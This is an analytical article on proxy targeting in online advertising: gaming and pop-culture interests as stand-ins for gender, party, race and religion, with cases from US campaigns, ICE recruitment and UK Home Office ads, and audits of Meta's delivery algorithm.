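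However, the poll had only 477 Harris voters and 373 Trump voters, so it could easily have missed a true gap of about five points in either direction. If 21.5% of Trump voters and 16.5% of Harris voters played on a console, for example, Trump voters would be about 58% of the two groups' console players, compared with 51% of the two groups overall. The poll makes a strong partisan lean unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

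Related hobbies can differ in their political leanings. In an article on the same poll, YouGov reported that Harris led by one point among registered voters who had ever played tabletop role-playing games and trailed by four among those who never had.

### From gaming to men to Republicans

Console players are mostly men, and men lean Republican, but the combined effect on console players' politics is small. Without a direct measurement, people often assume that gamers must lean Republican because most are men.

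The best data for the second step, from gender to politics, come from Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (2025), which covers only people whose turnout Pew confirmed in official records. Trump won 55% of men and 46% of women, leading Harris by 12 points among men and trailing her by 7 among women. The Liberal Patriot's *A Final, Comprehensive Look at How Trump Won in 2024*, which compares several studies of this kind, puts his lead among men at 13 points.

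If s is the share of men in an audience, Trump's expected lead in points is

12s − 7(1 − s) = 19s − 7

| Audience | Men's share | Trump's expected lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All American Facebook users in 2018 | 45.8% | 1.7 points |
| "Game consoles" | 60.9% | 4.6 points |
| "Console gamers" | 67.5% | 5.8 points |
| Men only | 100% | 12 points |

Selecting "console gamers" raises Trump's expected share of the vote from 50.1% to 52.1% and his lead by about 4 points. A Trump voter would be about 1.09 times as likely as a Harris voter to be in the category, well inside the range that Speicher and colleagues treated as acceptable. This ratio is also consistent with the YouGov poll, because it implies that the shares of Trump and Harris voters who are in the category differ by less than two points. No gaming category could predict a Trump vote much better through gender alone, since even an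 all-male audience would have voted only 55% for Trump.

The effect shrinks this much because an interest in gaming is an imperfect predictor of gender, which is itself an imperfect predictor of how people vote. The category changes men's share of the audience by about 22 points, and men were 9 points more likely than women to vote for Trump, so the share of Trump voters changes by 22% of 9 points, or about 2 points.

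This analysis assumes that men in the gaming category vote like other men, that women in it vote like other women, and that people in the category turn out at similar rates. It also combines Facebook labels from 2018 with votes from 2024. The assumption about how men and women vote is the weakest part, because console players differ from other people of their sex in more than their hobby.

Age can reverse the political lean that an audience's gender mix suggests. According to Morning Consult, only 27% of console players belong to Generation X or the baby boom generation, compared with about half of computer and phone players. Men under 50 split almost evenly in 2024, with 49% for Trump and 48% for Harris. Pew Research Center found that voters under 50 overall favoured Harris by 7 points, which implies that women under 50 favoured her by 14 or 15. An audience that is two-thirds male and entirely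 under 50 would then have backed Harris by about 4 points, while one with the same gender mix but drawn from all ages would have backed Trump by 6.

A realistic console audience falls between these cases. Pew's totals also imply that men over 50 backed Trump by about 20 points, while women over 50 were close to evenly split. If three-quarters of the audience is under 50 and two-thirds of each age group is male, the two candidates are within about a point of each other. The effects of having more men and more young people roughly cancel out, which may be why the YouGov poll found no difference.

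Surveys disagree about the youngest voters, however. *2024 Election Edition* (Cox, 2024) reports that 56% of young men and 40% of young women voted for Trump in AP VoteCast, a separate election survey. At those rates, a young audience that was two-thirds male would have given him about 51% of its votes, compared with 47% for a young audience with Facebook's usual mix of men and women. The mostly male audience would have leaned more toward Trump but still been close to evenly divided.

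An interest in shooter games doesn't show which way an audience leans politically, because the players' gender and age have opposite effects. Shooter players are more male than puzzle players, which by gender alone would add about 2.5 points to Trump's share, but they are also much younger. According to the Entertainment Software Association, 57% of players aged 14 to 29 regularly play shooters and 51% play puzzle games, compared with 9% and 74% of those over 61.

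Race could matter more than either. Nationally, 83% of Black voters backed Harris and 15% backed Trump. If one voter in eight is Black, and the ratio of 4.91 that Speicher and colleagues found for online games in North Carolina held across the country, Trump would get only about 39% of the votes in that category, and a gaming interest would be a fairly strong proxy for Democrats. The racial skew may be a quirk of one Facebook label, since 22% of Black adults and 18% of white adults told YouGov that they played on a console every week. Young men's votes also differed by race. About six in ten white men under 30 and about a third of Black men voted for Trump, while Latino men were evenly split, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Young men swung to the right for Trump* (2024).

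An advertiser trying to reach Republicans could get a more Republican audience by adding a second category. Suppose another interest is twice as common among Trump voters as among Harris voters, and that the same ratio holds among console gamers. Trump's share of the two-party vote would be about 69% among people in both categories, compared with 53% in "console gamers" alone. Nearly all of that increase comes from the second interest, and the gaming category mostly makes the audience smaller and more male.

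The second step of the chain can also change between elections. Biden won men under 50 by 10 points in 2020, but Trump narrowly carried them in 2024. The centre-left think tank Third Way reported in *Where Do Young Men Stand Ahead of the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats had gained 16 points among young white men compared with Harris's result, though it warned that the gain might not last. A man who plays *Call of Duty* has the same Facebook label from one election to the next, but the label's political meaning has changed.

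### How campaigns have used games

Both presidential campaigns treated gaming as a way to reach young men in 2024, but most of their known efforts did not use interest targeting.

The Harris campaign bought static and video ads on IGN, a large games news site, and showed them only in battleground states. The campaign said that about 80% of the site's audience was male, according to The Spokesman-Review's *With ads on IGN, Harris and allies make a push*. This is contextual advertising, the same method as buying a page in *Men's Health*. The ad goes to whoever visits a particular page, whether or not a platform has labeled them a gamer, so labeling mistakes don't affect who sees it.

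Harris's campaign advertised on the gaming site IGN to reach young men, among whom it was losing ground. If IGN's American readers had voted like other men and women, Trump would have led among them by about 8 points. The campaign used gaming as a proxy for gender and age, and did not need it to be a proxy for party.

The campaign also put ads in mobile games, on sports betting platforms and on YouTube, according to Benzinga's *Kamala Harris connects with gamers via Fortnite in final campaign countdown*. Women play phone games at least as often as men, so these games are an odd choice for reaching men, although a campaign can choose individual games with a male audience. The campaign also released a map for the game *Fortnite* called Freedom Town. Players collected building supplies to construct homes and lower housing costs, and could shoot exploding footballs at each other, TIME reported.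 Anyone with the code could enter, so people saw the map only if they chose to.

Presidential campaigns had used video games before. Barack Obama's campaign advertised on billboards inside the racing game *Burnout Paradise* in 2008, and Joe Biden's promoted virtual yard signs in *Animal Crossing* in 2020 (Washington Examiner, 2024).

Trump's campaign relied more on personalities. He appeared with the YouTuber Logan Paul and the streamer Adin Ross, and a spokesman argued that Harris had to pay for an audience that already supported Trump. The Spokesman-Review also mentions that his campaign targeted digital ads at young men, but it doesn't describe the targeting settings, so some of the ads may have been targeted by interest. The Democratic vice-presidential candidate, Tim Walz, played *Madden NFL* and *Crazy Taxi* with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the streaming site Twitch,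 according to Scripps News' *VP Harris launches Fortnite map*.

The Harris and Trump campaigns had little reason to use gaming as a stand-in for gender on Facebook and Instagram, because Facebook's restrictions on selecting men or women applied to ads for housing, jobs and credit, not to election ads. Between 21 July and 31 August 2024, nearly 65% of the Harris campaign's spending on the two platforms went on ads aimed at women, compared with 48% of the Trump campaign's, according to *Harris v. Trump* (2024) by Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism and Citizenship. The figures are based on Meta's ad library, a public archive of political ads, and may partly reflect which users Meta's delivery software showed the ads to.

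After losing, some Democrats planned to spend more time where young men already were. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a group called SAM had found that 95% of young men use YouTube every week, six in ten use Reddit and more than half use Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. These figures don't show how many other people a campaign on those sites would reach, and a site that nearly every young man uses is probably popular with everyone else too.

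Twitch has a narrower audience. Morning Consult found that 44% of console players use it, compared with 19% of all adults. Tubefilter reported that in 2026 New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, hosted a show there and activists used a coordinated stream to publicise the No Kings rallies. Viewers chose to watch these broadcasts or reached them through the site's recommendations, so an archive of political ads would contain no targeting settings for them.

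## Do advertisers use interests to reach or avoid groups they cannot select by name?

American political campaigns often choose interests whose followers lean towards one party, ethnic group or religion. They can't select those groups directly on Facebook or Instagram, because in early 2022 Meta removed many interest categories that referred openly to politics, race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Meta still let political advertisers select people by gender, age and location, so campaigns didn't need a proxy for gender. The evidence from elections is therefore mostly about proxies for party, race and religion.

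Showing that advertisers used proxies is easier than showing why. A campaign might target fans of a country singer because it can no longer select conservatives, or because its ad is about rural hospitals and many of the singer's fans live near one.

### Proxies for party in the 2022 midterms

The most detailed evidence comes from Sapiezynski and colleagues, who studied 22,479 accounts that ran political ads on Facebook before the 2022 midterm elections. Meta had begun to publish which interests each account included or excluded. The researchers measured how far 14,662 interests leaned towards each party. They built audiences from the voter files of seven southern states and compared how common each interest was among Democrats and Republicans. They also estimated an interest's leaning from the Facebook Pages linked to it.

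No interest was a perfect proxy, held only by supporters of one party. Interests that were popular in one party were popular in the other, so the share of Democrats with an interest and the share of Republicans with it had a correlation of 0.98. Interests can still reveal something about party, because the correlation mostly reflects how much interests differ in popularity. Suppose three broad interests cover 5%, 20% and 40% of Democrats and 5%, 21% and 39% of Republicans, while a hunting programme covers 1% of Democrats and 2.3% of Republicans. The correlation across the four is above 0.99, yet a Republican is 2.3 times as likely as a Democrat to be interested in the programme.

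Some real interests had skews about that large. *Duck Dynasty*, a reality show about a family that makes duck calls, had a skew score of 0.44 towards Republicans, and the rock musician and gun-rights campaigner Ted Nugent scored 0.40. *Black-ish*, a sitcom about a Black family, scored 0.41 towards Democrats. The table converts these scores into representation ratios and, for comparison, adds Facebook's "console gamers" category, based on Ali's 2018 data on men and women.

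| Interest | Group it leans towards | Size of skew score | Representation ratio | Group's share of the audience if both groups were the same size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Duck Dynasty* | Republicans | 0.44 | 2.6 | 72% |
| *Black-ish* | Democrats | 0.41 | 2.4 | 71% |
| Ted Nugent | Republicans | 0.40 | 2.3 | 70% |
| "Console gamers" | Men | 0.42 | 2.5 | 71% |
| "Console gamers" | Trump voters, through gender alone | 0.04 | 1.1 | 52% |

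The interest "Console gamers" was about as good a proxy for men as an interest in Ted Nugent was for Republicans, but it was nearly useless as a proxy for Republicans.

The party scores come from southern voters and may not hold across the country. Democrats in the South are more likely to be Black than Democrats elsewhere, so an interest popular with Black users, such as *Black-ish*, probably looks more Democratic in these data than it would nationally.

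Political advertisers spent millions of dollars on ads that included or excluded skewed interests like these. Of the interests that Republican accounts used, 46.7% leaned Republican and 9.6% leaned Democratic. Some of that gap could arise without partisan intent, since an advertiser choosing at random would pick more Republican-leaning interests if Facebook had more of them than Democratic-leaning ones in these seven states. But random choice would produce a ratio of nearly five to one only if the list of interests were very lopsided.

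The study's table of top interests contains no gaming category. We would expect this if campaigns were looking for proxies for party, because gaming leans only slightly towards either side.

### The fans campaigns wanted to avoid

In the closest races, the podcaster Joe Rogan drew more attention from campaigns than any other interest. *How political candidates are targeting you on social media* (Tolan, CNN) reviewed a month of ads from 20 competitive Senate and governor races and found that nine Democratic campaigns had kept some of their ads from Rogan's fans. *Targeting two Americas* (Axios, 2022) covered more than 93,000 targeting choices by 25 political spenders since July of that year. The most common choice was again to exclude Rogan's fans, which Democrats did for more than 900 ads.

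Democrats also excluded people interested in NASCAR, deer hunting, the outdoor retailer Bass Pro Shops, Kid Rock and Ted Nugent. Republicans excluded shoppers at Trader Joe's and Whole Foods Market from dozens of ads, and aimed others at customers of Chick-fil-A and Cracker Barrel. Both parties targeted people interested in Walmart, and neither excluded them.

As with gaming categories, excluding one small interest does very little, but excluding many works better. Suppose an interest covers 5% of Republicans and 2.1% of Democrats, about the same skew as the Ted Nugent interest. If a campaign excluded 20 such interests, and they were unrelated within each party, 36% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats would remain. A Democrat would be 1.8 times as likely as a Republican to be in the audience, but the campaign would lose about a third of the Democrats it wanted to reach. The real effect would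 be smaller because the same people would match several exclusions, since people who like Nugent often like Kid Rock too.

Campaigns also chose interests associated with ethnic groups. Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, aimed ads at people interested in reggaeton, Latin pop, "Spanish language", "Culture of Mexico" and "Latin American cuisine", and excluded fans of the country singer Jason Aldean. Axios reported that Democratic groups aimed hundreds of ads at fans of entertainers and genres such as the actress Issa Rae, the director Tyler Perry, hip-hop and salsa.

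Both parties used these methods. In the 20 races that Tolan reviewed, Democratic candidates spent over $4 million on ads on the two platforms in a month, while Republicans spent about $645,000. Florida senator Marco Rubio, one of the heaviest Republican users of interest targeting, put more than 85% of his Facebook spending into ads aimed at people with interests such as college football, deer hunting and *Southern Living* magazine.

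### Evading the ban or finding a receptive audience

Damon McCoy of New York University told CNN that campaigns were using interests as a proxy for groups, such as ethnic groups, that Facebook forbids them to target. The clearest support came from ad buyers. Strategists said that campaigns turned to pop culture interests after Meta removed political ones. Eric Reif of the Democratic firm Blue State said that they now had to research what music and television their audiences liked, using surveys, commercial data or figures from Spotify.

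But campaigns had used interest targeting for years before the ban, and they have other reasons to use it. Laura Edelson, a misinformation researcher at New York University, told Axios there was some good evidence that a message meant for one group can put off another. A campaign may exclude Rogan's fans to avoid annoying them or wasting money on people unlikely to donate. Megan Clasen of the Democratic firm Gambit Strategies said that interest targeting worked very well for raising money and building lists of supporters, but that campaigns trying to persuade voters did not want to exclude too many people.

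Simple evasion doesn't explain the spending pattern very well either. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the partisan skew of an interest's audience explained only 19% of the variation in the parties' spending on interests. If campaigns had chosen interests purely for their partisan lean, skew should have predicted spending much better. Errors in the skew scores account for some of the shortfall, and some choices look close to arbitrary. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democratic senator from Nevada, kept some ads away from people interested in *Saturday Night Live*. Beto O'Rourke, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, aimed ads at people interested in *BirdWatching* magazine and "drinking water".

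A low figure is evidence that partisan lean did not drive most choices, but advertisers could still have made a good deal of deliberate use of proxies. For example, some campaigns may have chosen Ted Nugent's fans because they are Republicans.

Some campaigns wanted to reach the other side's supporters. John Fetterman, the Democratic candidate for senator in Pennsylvania, aimed some ads at Rogan's fans, while O'Rourke targeted them with some ads and excluded them from others. A Democratic campaign can therefore select an interest that leans Republican because it wants Republicans to see the ad. This is also proxy targeting, but it lowers the match between an advertiser's party and the leaning of the interests it selects.

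The best way to tell whether advertisers chose an interest to get around targeting limits or because it was relevant to their message would be to compare each interest with the ad it was used for. If a Republican candidate shows hunters an ad about hunting seasons, the interest is relevant, but if he shows them one about income tax, he is probably using hunting as a proxy for politics. Researchers can't make this comparison for the 2022 campaigns, because Meta published weekly totals for each account and did not show which interests went with which ad.

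### Substitutes for the categories Meta removed

The comparison is sometimes possible for companies. The Markup, an investigative news site, ran a panel of Facebook users who shared data from their accounts, including the targeting of ads they saw. For *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind*, its reporters listed sensitive terms in late 2021 and recorded the other terms that Facebook's tools suggested to advertisers who searched for them. They used Facebook's audience estimates to calculate how many users each sensitive term shared with each suggested term. At the end of January 2022, they checked which terms remained.

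Facebook had removed the interest "BET", for the Black Entertainment Television channel, but still offered "BET Hip Hop Awards", whose audience overlapped with BET's by 99%. Advertisers could no longer select "Gay pride", but they could reach more than 13 million of the same users through "RuPaul's Drag Race". Facebook had also removed "Fox News Channel" but still offered "Judge Jeanine Piro", one of the channel's presenters. Of the users interested in Piro, 86% had also been interested in the channel.

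With a 99% overlap, an ad aimed at the awards show's fans would reach almost exactly the audience Facebook had just withdrawn. An ad aimed at Piro's fans would go mostly to people interested in Fox News, given the 86% overlap, but the overlap doesn't show how many Fox News followers the ad would miss. In the terms used for gaming categories, Piro has a high group share and an unknown recall.

Several companies were using the remaining terms. Starbucks aimed an ad for a pistachio latte at people interested in "Contemporary R&B", "telenovela", "Spanish language" and "K-pop". These interests have little to do with wanting a latte, so relevance is a weak explanation for the targeting, and Starbucks was almost certainly choosing audiences by ethnicity. This may have been ordinary marketing to a diverse public. The company did not respond to a request for comment.

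Relevance explains other cases better. The genealogy service Ancestry used the interests "African culture", "Afrobeat", "telenovela" and "BET Hip Hop Awards", and ethnic background is obviously connected to family history. Medtronic, which makes medical devices, used "Sugar substitute" to advertise an insulin pen after Facebook had removed "Diabetes mellitus awareness". That interest was relevant to the product because it indicated a health condition, so it was both relevant and a proxy. Facebook itself promoted its groups to people interested in *Vibe*, a music magazine that The Markup treated as a substitute for removed terms that reached Black users.

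SMASH Labs, a medical research group, recruits gay and bisexual men for studies through Facebook. Its recruitment consultant, Daniel Carr, told The Markup that Facebook's ban on terms like "LGBT culture" had forced the group to target pop culture interests such as "RuPaul's Drag Race" instead, and that recruitment had stayed steady. This is unusually good evidence that an advertiser chose an interest because it could no longer choose a group. It also shows that an advertiser can have a benign reason for doing so.

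### The 2024 and 2026 campaigns

Interest targeting remained popular in the 2024 US presidential election. Bruns (2025), in *Patterns in Social Media Ad Targeting in the 2024 US Presidential Election*, summarises a conference talk by the political scientist Mona Krewel, who analysed about 741,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from some 4,000 advertisers with party links. Most of the ads did not target voters by age or gender, and geographic targeting was generally broad. Advertisers narrowed their audiences mainly by personal interests. Krewel cautioned that nobody knows whether this targeting affects voters.

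Some of the interests advertisers chose in 2024 stood in for religion. The Forward reported that Elissa Slotkin, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, aimed nine Facebook ads at people interested in "Islamic studies". Michigan has a large Muslim population, but Facebook didn't offer Muslims as a category. The interest would also have included scholars of religion and some people who post about Islam because they dislike it.

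Other advertisers targeted people by location. 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims* describes how Future Coalition PAC, a political group that Elon Musk helped fund, used ZIP codes to present Kamala Harris as a close friend of Israel in parts of Michigan with relatively large Muslim populations. Its ads carried the opposite message in areas of Pennsylvania with relatively large Jewish populations. The Intercept (2024) reported that a Snapchat ad from the renamed group, FC PAC, went to Michigan ZIP codes with large Arab populations. The evidence of intent is strong because the same advertiser changed its message to suit the group it expected to find in each place.

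The *Final 2024 Report* (2024) from Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism and Citizenship estimates that the group spent $339,000 on 44 Facebook and Instagram ads, which users saw about 21 million times. The report also examined other groups that Musk helped fund. Duty to America PAC's ads went overwhelmingly to men, especially younger men, while 79% of RBG PAC's spending on abortion ads paid for showing them to women. Because these figures come from data on who received the ads, they can't show whether the groups selected a gender, selected interests that leaned towards one, or left the choice to Meta's delivery software.

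A third group, Building America's Future, ran ads attacking Democrats for trying to ban menthol cigarettes. The Syracuse researchers thought the ads were probably aimed at Black voters, because 81% of Black smokers and 34% of white smokers smoke menthols. Black smokers are therefore 2.4 times as likely as white smokers to smoke menthols, which makes menthols about as strong a proxy as *Black-ish* was for Democrats. But the proxy here is the subject of the ad, and the published data on the ads' recipients cover age, gender and state but not race, so the inference is based on the subject and the group's focus on North Carolina and Michigan.

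Campaigns can also reach a group by uploading a list of voters to create a custom audience. These lists may record party registration or race, so campaigns have less need to target interests such as Ted Nugent. *Midterms*, an online atlas of advertising for the November 2026 elections, warns that Meta's reports on custom audiences do not disclose who is in them. The interest targeting that researchers can see may therefore be the smaller part of campaigns' efforts to reach particular groups.

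The atlas estimates the money associated with an interest by multiplying an account's budget by the share that Meta reports for that interest. One ad can use many interests, so adding up these amounts would count the same dollars repeatedly. If a campaign spends $10,000 on an ad aimed at fans of either NASCAR or Cracker Barrel, each interest has $10,000 associated with it. The atlas also can't identify which ads used an interest in a particular place. Votta (2024) monitored 14,499 American political advertisers with the campaign group Who Targets Me, but Meta gave targeting data only for the previous 7, 30 or 90 days.

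In 2022, Democrats excluded Joe Rogan's fans by interest, but by the 2026 campaign Meta no longer allowed such exclusions in ordinary ad campaigns. Loomer, who writes about Meta's ad tools, noted in February 2026 that most targeting choices had become only suggestions. A campaign that selects *Duck Dynasty* fans today may reach many people who have never shown an interest in the show, so the 2022 findings are better evidence of what campaigns want than of whom the same settings would reach now.

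### Recruiting immigration officers

Job ads are a better test of proxies for gender because Meta's rules stop employers from choosing an ad's audience by gender. The plan for one American recruitment campaign was to use interests that lean heavily male and conservative.

In December 2025, The Washington Post's *ICE plans $100 million ‘wartime recruitment’ push targeting gun shows, military fans* described a 30-page strategy for hiring thousands of deportation officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Officials planned to show ads to people interested in "military and veterans' affairs", "physical training" or "conservative news and politics", and to people with "patriotic" or "conservative-leaning" lifestyles. They also planned to reach listeners to country music, conservative radio and podcasts about patriotism, true crime and men's interests. They would use lookalike targeting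 to find accounts that resembled followers of conservative thinkers, gun rights groups and makers of tactical gear. ICE also planned to send ads to the phones of people who had been near military bases, gun shows, NASCAR races or college campuses.

Some of these choices have a plausible link to the job. Deportation officers need to be fit, and military experience may be useful. It is harder to see how an interest in conservative news would make someone better at the work. An official could argue that conservatives are more likely to apply, but would then be conceding that the ads were meant to reach people by their politics.

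Only the podcasts about men's interests mentioned men openly, but several of the other choices would also have made the audience more male. The plan also budgeted for ads on gaming consoles, whose players are about two-thirds male, so these ads would have reached mostly men without any interest label. The consoles appeared in a long list with internet-connected televisions, streaming services, newspapers, billboards and box trucks, which suggests that officials wanted wide coverage and may not have chosen consoles for their male audience.

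ICE's ads were more ordinary than its plan, as far as the platforms' public archives show. The Washington Post found that the agency had run ads on Google, LinkedIn, Instagram and Facebook, and had aimed the Facebook ads at military veterans and people looking for entry-level jobs. Most American veterans are men, so this targeting leaned male too, but the archives did not show ICE targeting the conservative interests in the plan. ICE's digital spending was a fraction of what the strategy had proposed for Google and Meta. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, did not dispute the details the newspaper listed, but did not say how much it had spent or whether the strategy had changed.

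The Intercept's *Lawmakers Call on Meta to Stop Running ICE Ad Featuring Neo-Nazi Anthem* reports on a 2026 letter from Representatives Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal. They wrote that the department had spent more than $2.8 million on recruitment ads on Facebook and Instagram between March and December 2025, and had paid Meta another $500,000 beginning in August. These payments total about 3% of the planned $100 million, which was meant to cover many other media as well. Balint worried that the government was using its money to attract some demographic groups and push others aside.

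The department said that it had received more than 220,000 applications and that over 85% of new hires had law enforcement experience. Those numbers don't show how much the targeting contributed, because ICE had also dropped its age limits and offered signing bonuses of up to $50,000.

The evidence is firmer for another set of ads, because Meta's archive records what the department bought. The department spent more than $1 million in 90 days on ads urging undocumented immigrants to leave the country, and aimed them at people interested in "Latin music", "Spanish as a second language" and "Mexican cuisine". Facebook has no category for immigration status, so the department used interests in language and culture instead.

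Interests like these can't pick out such a small group. Suppose 4% of users are undocumented and they are three times as likely as everyone else to have an interest in Latin music. Only about 11% of the audience with that interest would be undocumented, and the rest would be citizens and legal residents. One listener on the music service Pandora, who said she was a US citizen who liked reggaeton, complained that department ads telling her to "go home" played in nearly every other ad slot. She could not tell whether her taste in music was the reason.

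### The British government's ads to migrants

The UK Home Office tried to discourage people from crossing the English Channel in small boats, but no platform lets advertisers select refugees near Calais as an audience. *The UK Uses Targeted Facebook Ads To Deter Migrants*, written by a University of Edinburgh academic for New Lines Magazine, describes how the Home Office and its contractors combined commercial categories as a substitute.

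One profile combined the Arabic language with 40 interests and 13 places in France and Belgium, many of them small towns on the way to the coast. The interests included the Afghan Premier League, Syrian cuisine, the music of Iran, the national football teams of Iraq and Vietnam, and mobile phone companies in Syria and Afghanistan. Another was Syrianska FC, a football club in Sweden. Facebook could show the ads specifically to people travelling through the 13 places. The messages, in languages including Arabic, Pashto and Vietnamese, threatened arrest for anyone who helped to drive a boat and warned that larger ships would destroy small ones.

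Some of these campaigns relied relatively little on interests and selected people mainly by language and location. One ad went to all Arabic speakers in Brussels, and another to Vietnamese speakers in Calais who had recently been elsewhere in Europe. Adding conditions could narrow the audience sharply. For Arabic speakers who had just left Brussels, adding "away from family" cut the audience from 500,000 to 5,000.

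Even so, the ads reached people far from the Channel. The archive recorded viewers in Punjab, Mexico and Jordan, because people who had recently been in Brussels had travelled on. Many others who matched the profile would have been Arabic-speaking residents of Belgium, or visitors on holiday or business. The article argues that such ads could make these people feel stigmatised and were very unlikely to stop anyone who had already reached the coast. The archive only partly supports the claim about stigma, because it shows that unintended people saw the ads but not how they reacted. The Home Office's narrower targeting reached fewer unintended people but required more intrusive profiling.

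Other British public bodies used the same method to offer help. The London borough of Tower Hamlets invited Muslim residents to a public meeting about hate crime by aiming an ad at people interested in topics such as hijab fashion, Islamic banking and Ramadan recipes. It also used a Facebook measure, since withdrawn, of how much people engaged with online content during Ramadan. A campaign to support small businesses tried to reach London's ethnic minorities by targeting people interested in afro-textured hair, the Pakistan and West Indies cricket teams, Pentecostalism and the Nigerian singer Wizkid.

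Tower Hamlets also excluded 16 interests, including drinking, gambling, Fox Nation and the far-right commentator Katie Hopkins. Facebook's labels ignore context, so someone who often comments angrily on posts about Islam could receive the same interests as a practising Muslim. The council probably excluded Fox Nation and Hopkins to filter out some of these people, whom it least wanted at the meeting. Excluding drinkers and gamblers relied on a cruder assumption about how Muslims live, and would have left out any Muslim resident whom Facebook had labelled as interested in either.

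## Does the skew remain when the advertiser selects no interests?

An advertiser who selects no interests can still reach an audience that is mostly one sex, race or party. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) advertised jobs on Facebook and gave every ad the same target audience and budget. Their ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and their ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Choosing "console gamers" in 2018 would have produced an audience that was 67.5% male, so Facebook's choice of viewers sorted people by sex more strongly than the gaming category would have.

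Facebook made that choice through delivery optimisation, which doesn't need information about anyone's sex or politics to sort people by them.

### How an auction can favour one group

Whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram and there is room for an ad, Meta holds an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that person. The ad with the highest total value wins, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* gives the formula:

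total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is a rating of the ad's content, including its image and text. Advertisers usually set only a budget and let Meta's software choose the bid for each person, so Meta controls all three numbers and the advertiser sees none of them.

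A small difference in predicted clicks can make a large difference in who sees an ad. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women each open Facebook once while the ad is running. The software predicts that 2% of the men and 1.5% of the women would click. If we ignore the quality score, the ad is worth 2 cents in the auction for a man and 1.5 cents in the auction for a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from 1 to 3 cents, the employer's ad wins half of the auctions for men and a quarter of those for women. It reaches 500 men and 250 women, so two-thirds of its audience is male.

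The men in this example are a third more likely to click but twice as likely to see the ad. How much the auction magnifies the difference depends on the competition. If rival ads were worth anything from 0 to 3 cents, the audience would be only 57% male. A bid of $2 would win every auction for both sexes and remove the skew, so an advertiser who can't pay much may get the most skewed audience.

The same thing can happen when the software has no information about sex. Suppose it has learned only that people in the "console gamers" category click 2.5% of the time and everyone else 1.5%. If rival ads are again worth 1 to 3 cents, the ad wins three-quarters of the auctions for gamers and a quarter of the rest. In 2018 the category included 14.5% of men and 5.9% of women, so the ad would reach about 323 men and 280 women, making its audience 54% male. One weak proxy produces only a small skew,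 but a platform can combine thousands of clues about a person.

The software then updates its predictions using early clicks, but this doesn't always correct a mistake. Suppose women would click as often as men, but the software predicted they would click less. The 250 women who saw the ad would click about five times instead of the predicted three or four. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the software could keep under-delivering to women until the employer's budget ran out.

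### Job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues tested several parts of this process separately, beginning with price. Lambrecht and Tucker had earlier found that an ad for science and technology careers reached more men than women, even though women who saw it clicked more often. They suspected that women cost more to reach because more advertisers wanted them. To test this, Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Audiences were over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest, as this explanation would predict.

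The researchers then kept the budget constant and changed the ad. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was more than 90% female. The picture had the largest effect. In one test, the researchers swapped the pictures about six and a half hours into the run, and within an hour the shares of men and women had reversed, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

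To test whether Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures itself, the researchers made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image file still held the original. They aimed these ads at all American users. The ads with hidden stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for those with hidden feminine pictures. The visible versions produced almost the same results. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so the software must have predicted which sex would like them.

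For the job test, the researchers advertised eleven occupations with five pictures for each. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so they used North Carolina voter records to build an audience whose white members lived in one set of television markets and whose Black members lived in another. They could then infer a viewer's race from their location. The audience for the lumber job ads was 72% white, and the audience for the taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Housing ads showed little skew by sex, but the Black share of their audiences ranged from 51% to more than 72%, depending on the property.

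An employer could reply that few women want to be lumberjacks or have the skills. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) addressed skills in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by comparing ads for similar jobs at companies with different proportions of men and women on staff. For example, they advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers in its British operation were men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where more than half were women. They also compared ads for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. Anyone qualified for one job in a pair was roughly as qualified for the other, so differences in skill could not explain a gap between the two audiences.

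The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, budgeting $50 per ad. In all nine Facebook trials, the ad for the company or industry with more women on its staff reached a significantly more female audience. On LinkedIn, the difference was not significant in eight of nine trials and was borderline in the other. The LinkedIn result is less certain because the platform didn't report viewers by sex. The researchers had to infer it from location, which was missing for 31% to 43% of viewers in the runs they broke down.

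The researchers had set the Facebook ads to reach people likely to apply. When they instead set the ads to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of the nine trials. An employer can therefore reduce the skew by choosing a different goal, but probably can't remove it.

### Paying more to reach the other party

For *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $13,000 testing whether delivery also sorts people by politics. They copied a Donald Trump ad and a Bernie Sanders ad, added a neutral ad encouraging people to vote, and targeted all three at the same North Carolina voters. The audience was 69% Democratic for the Sanders ad, 47% for the neutral ad and 39% for the Trump ad.

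Price accounts for part of this sorting. In an audience it had labelled conservative, Facebook charged $15.39 per 1,000 views for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad. On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 people and the Trump ad 7,588. The pattern reversed among liberals. After a week, reaching 1,000 of them had cost over $40 with the Trump ad and $21 with the Sanders ad.

A campaign that wants to persuade the other side may therefore pay more to reach each voter. When John Fetterman aimed ads at Joe Rogan's fans in 2022, he may have paid more than a Republican would have. Choosing a broad audience doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the platform more freedom to pick sympathetic viewers.

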